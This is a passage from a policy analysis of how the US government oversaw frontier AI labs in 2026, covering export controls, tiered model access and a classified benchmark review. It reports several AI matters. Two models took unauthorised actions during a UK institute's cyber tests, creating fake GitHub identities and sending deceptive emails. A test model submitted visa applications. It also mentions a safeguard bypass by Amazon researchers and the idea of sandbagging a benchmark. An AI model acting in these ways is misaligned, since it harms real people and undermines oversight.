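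(240 + 560 × 0.5) / 800 = 65%

of its research capacity on the main model. Temporary clearances, which the agency can grant to citizens with clean records, would reduce the loss. Some researchers might also refuse the process or fail it.

Everyone would move to computers that the agency has authorised, and inspectors could look into any room the lab controls. An official would have to approve papers that draw on the classified work. The lab probably couldn't sell the model, because its weights might contain Top Secret information.

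Any commercial lab would instead train its main model on ordinary data and give a copy to a small cleared team, perhaps 40 citizens in a separate subsidiary, who would adapt it for the agency. The government can clear a subsidiary separately from its parent, and defense contractors with foreign owners often work this way. The French chief scientist would keep his job, and the training techniques would be as exposed to theft as before.

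Clearance rules therefore give a lab little reason to bring its most valuable work under them. They would change the main division only if the US government wanted to put classified information into the main model or found a way to classify the lab's own work.

### The offer in NSPM-11

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" by October 3. The partnerships are meant to protect the country's most advanced AI, including from distillation.

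The partnerships may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which government and company staff attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting employees
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centers
- technical support like that which defense contractors get

This is the first arrangement so far aimed at the labs' own secrets. It would help them identify attackers and check recruits' lives abroad, which private labs do badly. Labs wouldn't need a classified contract to take part, but officials could share the most useful intelligence only with cleared staff. The memorandum sets no security standard, gives nobody a right to inspect, and places no duty on companies that decline. It also doesn't change employment law, so a lab that used federal help to reject people by nationality could still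 be sued.

The same document gives the labs a reason for caution, because it orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and largely as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence.

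A lab that accepts help with vetting and data centers therefore reveals a lot about its staff and defences to agencies that may also be pressing it over contract terms. This doesn't prove officials would misuse the information, but a cautious lawyer would want written limits before the lab accepts. Part of the policy is also secret. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and outsiders can't tell whether it affects the labs.

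### Who should impose security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state involvement in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI will soon decide the military balance between countries and that the labs' security would not stop a determined state. In his view, only a government has the vetting powers, secure facilities and experience to do that. He expected the labs to end up in something like the relationship that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon.

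RAND's higher security levels also require government help, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim about abilities. His step from "labs need the state's help" to "the state should run the project" is weaker, because NSPM-11 offers help without control. State custody doesn't guarantee security either. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, was a cleared employee of a cleared contractor. Aschenbrenner also runs an investment fund built on his forecasts about AI, though that doesn't make them wrong.

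Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare the options more systematically in RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They interviewed experts and studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe four models and rate what each would achieve.

| Model | Who runs it | What makes labs comply | Security | Burden on industry |
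|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Inspections, penalties, suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The government's purchasing agency | Loss of federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity | Medium-low | Low |
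| Self-regulation with government help | Each lab | Market forces | Low | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that each model works roughly as designed. Mitch and colleagues themselves warn that a regime with weak verification or enforcement leaves gaps.

Authorisation for federal use is the closest of the four to facility clearance, since it applies only to companies that want the government's business. The threat of exclusion would probably influence a lab without forcing it to accept a rule that slowed its research, because a rich lab can turn down that business. Anthropic claims that its exclusion by the Pentagon cost it billions in lost business, partly because other military contractors were also barred from using its technology. But it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, months after the exclusion,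 as Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

Government-enforced standards would reach every high-risk developer, including those that sell nothing to the government. They would also protect a company's own weights, which facility clearance does not. Their cost would fall hardest on small firms, and the new institute would need experts whom the labs can pay far more. Congress would have to act, because the June 2 executive order expressly rules out its use to create mandatory licensing, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

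Under industry certification, companies would write their own rules. They know best which controls would work in an AI lab, but they would be tempted to set the standard low enough for everyone to pass. NSPM-11 closely resembles the remaining model, self-regulation with government help. Mitch and colleagues expect that approach to improve security only in certain areas and only at participating labs. It could still be a sensible first step if officials used it to learn which defences work before writing anything into law.

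*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes sorting models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and requiring stricter safeguards at each higher level. Federal science, defense, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own staff in contractors' factories.

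Grading is fairer than one rule for everyone, since a model that can't do much harm doesn't need strict security. But a nuclear facility's hazard depends largely on how much material it holds, which inspectors can measure. A model's dangerous abilities may appear only after someone finds the right way to prompt it, so officials could put it in too low a category until it was too late to protect it. The scheme also aims mainly to prevent accidents and misuse, so an examiner who makes a lab safer doesn't necessarily make its weights harder to steal. Each examiner is also another person who could leak information.

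*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) makes the most direct appeal to presidential power. It argues that Washington must treat frontier labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The argument is strongest where a theft would hurt the public more than the company. A president can also move faster than Congress.

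But presidential action is easy to undo. NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum on the same subject that President Biden had issued less than two years earlier, and a lab can't plan a secure building around rules that may last one term. A president who can act alone to set a lab's security conditions could also use them as leverage in other disputes.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI because its security risks are real, but he warns that blind trust would leave it with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that spread some of the power around. Facility clearance has a few modest features that do this, such as written rules and an appeals panel outside the agency that awarded the contract. A lab that accepted help under NSPM-11 would have only the protections it negotiated, since the White House memorandum,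 by its own terms, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

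## Restricted access to the strongest models

A lab can keep a model's weights secret and still sell access to it, because customers send requests to the lab's servers and get back only answers. Before 2026, the labs mostly sold their best released models to anyone who paid. In 2026, they began to announce a model, publish its test scores, and let only selected customers use it at full strength.

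The older regimes have no exact counterpart to this. People with security clearances can't praise a classified system in public, but in November a Mozilla engineer called one of Anthropic's restricted models "astonishingly good", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The arms trade is closer, since a manufacturer can show a fighter jet at an air show and then sell it only to government-approved buyers. But those buyers take the jet home, whereas a lab's customer never holds the model and can lose access within hours.

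### The tiers in 2026

Anthropic planned a wide release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for February 2026. Dario Amodei later said the company had delayed it four months to build better safeguards, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure critical software.

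On June 9 Anthropic released the next version as two products built on the same underlying model, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two differ in their safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable and what it produces. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful cyber task, it blocks Fable from responding, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

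Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too. It expects people to find tricks that get requests slightly past the limit, and the wide margin keeps those requests from reaching anything dangerous. It also means that Fable refuses some legitimate work from ordinary users. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In early testing, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company considers the new model's safeguards just as robust.

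Anthropic's test scores suggest that the customers selected for access to Mythos 5.2 gain more from its missing safeguards than from its greater ability. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, found 81.3% when Anthropic switched off its safeguards, or about 150 fewer. But published vulnerabilities are a fairly easy test, since the training data may have included descriptions of them.

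OpenAI made a similar division in August, when it split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers and gave the higher one a more advanced model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI planned to release it broadly but give only a limited group of testers its full cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to some customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, according to Business Today.

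### Who chooses the users

The labs normally decide who gets access to their strongest models. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the intended users as "qualifying security professionals". In December, Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for the US government, where customers must pass the same verification and meet further requirements, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

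The companies have announced what kind of user they want, but a rejected applicant has no known outside body to appeal to. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse". It adds that even some researchers with access don't understand what kind of access they have. A company doesn't usually have to justify refusing a customer, but refusal matters more when the product is the best available tool for defending a hospital's network.

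### The export-control letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, and Lutnick expressly included Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, and Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

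Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including its own foreign staff. The company's other models stayed available, and some early users kept access to Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these users included Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, but that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

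Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

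Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, though the company said the Commerce Department's own AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government's best argument was probably about timing. If the bypass had opened up the full abilities of Mythos, waiting for proof would have given attackers time to use them. This could justify a brief suspension while experts looked at the report, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the models offline for 18 days.

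On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the licence requirement. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were selected. The first model to return was the one with fewer safeguards, so Commerce apparently trusted a list of users more than it trusted Anthropic's classifiers.

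OpenAI was in a similar position that day. At the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive testing was fine but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

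Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models".

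### The legal argument and the precedent

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can privately notify a single company of such a requirement through an "is informed" letter. It had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security noted, but using one to control access to an AI model was new.

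Answering a question from a foreign user is probably not an export. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and a Fable user sees neither the model's weights nor its architecture or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

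Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough answers can distil the model, so access gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because distillation can produce a competing model without recovering the original design. Anthropic has warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way, which gives Commerce's argument some support.

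The letter's scope is harder to defend. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought there was a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but called it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked Commerce whether it had followed the statute's public notice process. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23.

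Withdrawing the letter settled none of these questions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the outcome to a truce, and Commerce could send a similar letter to any lab about its next model. The June 2 executive order did not require licensing, but four weeks later Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce had obtained the power to approve one company's product, though the order gave it no such power over the industry.

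In November Commerce published a rule on remote access, but BIS (2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and servers. The rule also removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data center operators can look up the computing power above which the rule applies, but labs have no comparable public threshold for access to their models and can only guess when Commerce might intervene.

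In its June letter, Commerce claimed control over who used the models, but the letter was not a classification order and did not stop Anthropic from talking about them. The company published its objections the same day and later discussed Amazon's findings in detail.

### Tiers, clearances, licences and staged releases

The labs' user tiers borrow something from several older practices.

| Question | Lab's user tier | Security clearance | Export licence | Staged release |
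|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The lab, sometimes with the government | A federal agency | The Commerce Department | The company |
| Whom do they assess? | Mostly organisations and security teams | Individuals | The recipient, the destination and the use | Usually nobody |
| Are the criteria public? | In outline | Yes, 13 guidelines | Yes, except for private letters | As the company chooses |
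| Is there an appeal? | None known outside the lab | Yes, to a panel | Yes, within Commerce | No |
| When does the limit end? | When the lab decides | When the government declassifies the information | When the rules change or Commerce grants a licence | At the next stage |

Like security clearances, the tiers require applicants to show that their work needs access. But a clearance also depends on an individual's background, while the labs mainly check that an organisation does genuine security work. Export licensing focuses on nationality, which the labs' programmes did not do before June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider controls that check users' nationality, so the letter may push the tiers in that direction.

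RUSI sees the tiers as a consolidation of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. The two are similar, but OpenAI eventually made the full GPT-2 model available to everyone. Anthropic's programme covers "new models moving forward", so its users may stay in separate tiers indefinitely.

### The hidden frontier

Labs also have models that no customer can use, which *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, calls the hidden frontier. Its main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be released to the public for months.

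Part of the gap exists because testing a new model takes months. Another part comes from safeguards, since employees may use versions without the limits that the public gets. Just Security describes internal models as typically more capable and less constrained. Public access to Mythos was delayed between February and June 2026. Since then, Fable's users have had the same underlying model with some of its abilities blocked.

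The gap may grow if models become good at AI research and labs keep them for their own use. Google already had a coding assistant trained on its own data that only its engineers could use, according to AI Frontiers. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their cyber models to selected outsiders. Labs sometimes reveal what an internal model can do, as OpenAI did when it published mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. But they choose which results to publish, so outsiders can't measure the gap.

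Secrecy makes these models harder to oversee and does not necessarily protect them from theft. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The labs have generally not said where they fall on RAND's security scale, though Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 used the phrase "aligned with RAND SL2". Even if that claim is accurate, SL2 is not meant to stop a foreign state, which would have to steal the newest internal model to take the lead.

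AI Frontiers recommends that the government require labs to report on their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. It also suggests expanding the government's voluntary tests to earlier stages of development.

### Whether rationing is worth its costs

The main security argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one analyst using Mythos Preview had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

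The Linux project cost $1.2 million, TechCrunch reported, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about

$1,200,000 / 948 ≈ $1,270

per flaw, which many criminals could afford. The average leaves out the skill of OpenAI's own staff, but it shows why a lab might hesitate to sell such a model to everyone.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, and Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 flaws have been fixed. At a hypothetical rate of 20,000 fixes a month, 49,000 would still be open after four months. Anthropic expects checking the findings to become the bottleneck. Open models are only about four months behind, so attackers may get comparable tools before defenders finish.

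Limiting access can also hold defenders back. Some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Attackers also don't always need the best model. RUSI notes that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets by combining a commercially available model with its own software.

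The political damage is largely outside the United States. European users learned in June that they could lose access to a model overnight, and RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards open Chinese models. RUSI also warns that the US government can pressure labs one at a time when they share no standard for access. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company had little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Being a trusted partner may also be commercially valuable, which gives labs a reason not to complain.

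A delay of a few months for cyber abilities seems reasonable on this evidence, especially for models without safeguards. The lack of accountability is much harder to defend. A lab could publish the requirements for each tier and the number of applicants it rejects, and let an outside body hear appeals, without telling hackers anything useful. The government could do something similar. Anthropic has said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. That process would have required Commerce to show Anthropic its evidence in writing, and customers could have known which rule had ended their access to the model.

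## The US government's confidential review of new models

On June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce sent Anthropic its export-control letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives officials a more regular way to examine powerful models before release. The order sets up a voluntary review of how well new models can attack computer systems. The secrecy in this review comes mainly from the government, which classified the test and has not published the procedure.

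### What the order provides

Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending government networks. It also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Only one section covers the review of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things.

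The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring models, and a cyber benchmark might include finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The agencies use the scores to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not otherwise define the term "covered frontier model".

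The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The government's 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May had allowed 90 days, and an earlier one would reportedly have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

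The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have created such a scheme in this order, because it invokes no statute that would support one. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot appeal under it.

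### What is classified and what is only unpublished

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework on time. The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". The framework is unclassified, but the White House decided not to release it. An official said the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

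Officials must be able to justify the benchmark's classification and must decide when it will end, but nobody has to give a reason for leaving an unclassified document unpublished or set a date for releasing it.

The framework's status means someone could obtain it through a freedom of information request to the Treasury, which might still remove companies' confidential business information. The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for documents that officials would prefer not to publish. Hickok complained in June that nobody would be able to get the benchmark's criteria or results through such requests (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). That is probably right, since the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

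### Who has seen the framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. On August 4, officials presented the finished version at the White House to those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms, which agreed to the arrangement. Only a handful of companies were in the room, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

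Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from press reports. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but Nolan's source said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of administration officials will review them.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry US officials, and developers can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

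In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked, among other things, whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-5.5 before its launch.

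### One model's passage through the review

Suppose a lab has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The table shows who would know what as the model goes through the review. The table is based on the order's text and the reports about the framework, so the real procedure may differ.

| Stage | The lab | Rival labs | Congress | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
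| The lab asks whether the model is covered | Knows it asked | Nothing | Nothing, unless members ask | Nothing |
| Officials run the benchmark | The findings officials choose to share | Nothing | A closed briefing, if members get one | Nothing |
| The NSA director decides | The verdict, perhaps the threshold | Nothing | As above | Nothing |
| Officials examine the model for up to 30 days | The questions they ask | Nothing | As above | Nothing, unless the lab announces it |
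| The lab and officials pick trusted partners | The list | Names that become public | As above | Names that become public |
| The lab releases the model | All of the above | The product and its system card | As the public, plus any briefing | The product and its system card |

Even within a lab, only cleared staff can read classified findings, and most researchers at commercial labs have never had a reason to get a clearance. Hickok warns that some of a model's developers might therefore not know how it scored. The people best able to fix a dangerous ability might learn that it exists but not the details.

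Experience also gives large labs an advantage. If officials tell each lab its model's score and whether the model is covered, a lab with an uncovered model that scored 50 and a covered model that scored 70 knows that the threshold lies between those scores. Each further submission can narrow the range. A newcomer submitting its first model has no earlier results to use and has to guess the threshold.

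The officials also learn a good deal. The Congressional Research Service says labs may face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attack tests. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from METR, the assessor to which it gives the most access. The research service also warns that federal systems holding such details would become a target for hackers.

The delay hurts a lab with a short lead. Thirty days is about a quarter of the estimated four-month gap between closed and open models, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have been three quarters. The lab loses less than this in practice, because it needs some of that time for its own testing anyway, and rivals that submit their models are delayed by the same month.

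Officials will reportedly also keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the lab's own staff, although the phrase could refer to government employees. If she is right, the restriction would address a risk, since labs often use a model internally before they release it. It would also come closer than any other part of the review to controlling a lab's daily work.

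### The testing centre stops publishing

The government was testing models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted theirs to a small Commerce Department centre since 2024, and other leading labs joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market Florida think tank that prefers this arrangement to new legislation. The centre's name changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump told agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

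The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on November 8 that CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The center broke no promise and did not have to change any rule, since its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public results.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The claim rests on their anonymous accounts, as the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

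The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as acting director. Its limited funding and leadership turnover are an alternative explanation for the missing reports, because a small office without a permanent leader may have less to publish. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

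A government can keep publishing test results, as Britain does. Its AI Security Institute disclosed that in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. These included creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the report embarrassed the institute as well as the labs. When a company cites CAISSI's good opinion of its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June, outsiders can check the claim only if the centre publishes its own account.

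### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls on dangerous model behavior, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to read the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

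An auditor who finds a serious problem reports to the company's own board. The four commitments, as Baker Botts lists them, do not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government. The accord may still improve safety at the six companies, but outsiders would have to infer that from how the models behave.

Trump then named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal policy. The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to report on risks and opportunities. It will also commission a study from the president's science advisers. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification"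 of incidents. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The force plans a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether to legally require these warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement might have shortened OpenAI's 30-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach if it had also covered foreign victims. For now, a lab that reports late doesn't break any of the force's rules, though some state and EU laws set their own deadlines.

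A lab might hesitate to send warnings because of who will receive them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official building the system, also reported on the military's move away from Anthropic's models. Labs would be more willing to report candidly if written rules barred the Pentagon from using incident reports in contract disputes.

### The arguments over secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that hackers who knew which exploits the benchmark tests for could work out which ones the government can and can't detect, as Hickok concedes. A lab that knew the tasks could also train a model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold, though it would gain little from this while the review is voluntary. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who supported the order on the related ground that the government has classified systems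 and knowledge of threats that companies lack.

An analysis in Semafor offers a more modest defence of the unpublished framework. It argues that officials aren't hiding much, because the science of testing models is so young that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It sees the review as useful mainly for warning the government of what is coming, including cyber abilities the government would want to keep private anyway. It still criticises the secrecy, noting that the government doesn't use secret tests for car safety or new medicines. If the framework really is thin, that is a weak reason to withhold it, since publishing it would reveal little.

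The critics' main objection is that nobody can contest a rule they can't read. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that a future conflict with the administration could seriously harm a company.

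Events in June and July gave the licensing charge some support. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other lab. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-innovation think tank, had reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

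All of this happened before officials had finished the framework, so it is unknown how the administration treats labs under written rules. The framework could restrain officials by setting a time limit and a procedure, but labs can't publicly hold officials to the limit because the public hasn't seen it. No lab is known to have refused a review, and a refusal would be the best test of whether the scheme is voluntary.

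The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, argues that a civilian agency should handle oversight. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her party will control both chambers from January 2027 and that its members have promised to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Democrats could subpoena the framework or publicly ask for it.

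A public threshold combined with a secret test might satisfy both sides. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If L is the model's average loss (using natural logarithms), then

perplexity = eᴸ.

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning it is as unsure as if it were choosing between seven or eight equally likely words. OpenAI has published its perplexity over time even though the figures are competitively sensitive, and says it can't tell whether other labs follow comparable standards. The government could use a published figure like this to decide which models to test, while keeping the cyber tasks classified so that attackers learn nothing about them. Labs could then predict which models would need a review. But perplexity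 measures general ability, so this rule could miss a smaller model trained specifically to hack.

### The test, the results and the model

The benchmark fits easily within the executive order on classification. The government makes and owns it, and one of the order's eight categories of classifiable information covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. Any agency might classify such a test, so its secrecy is weak evidence that the labs are becoming like government agencies.

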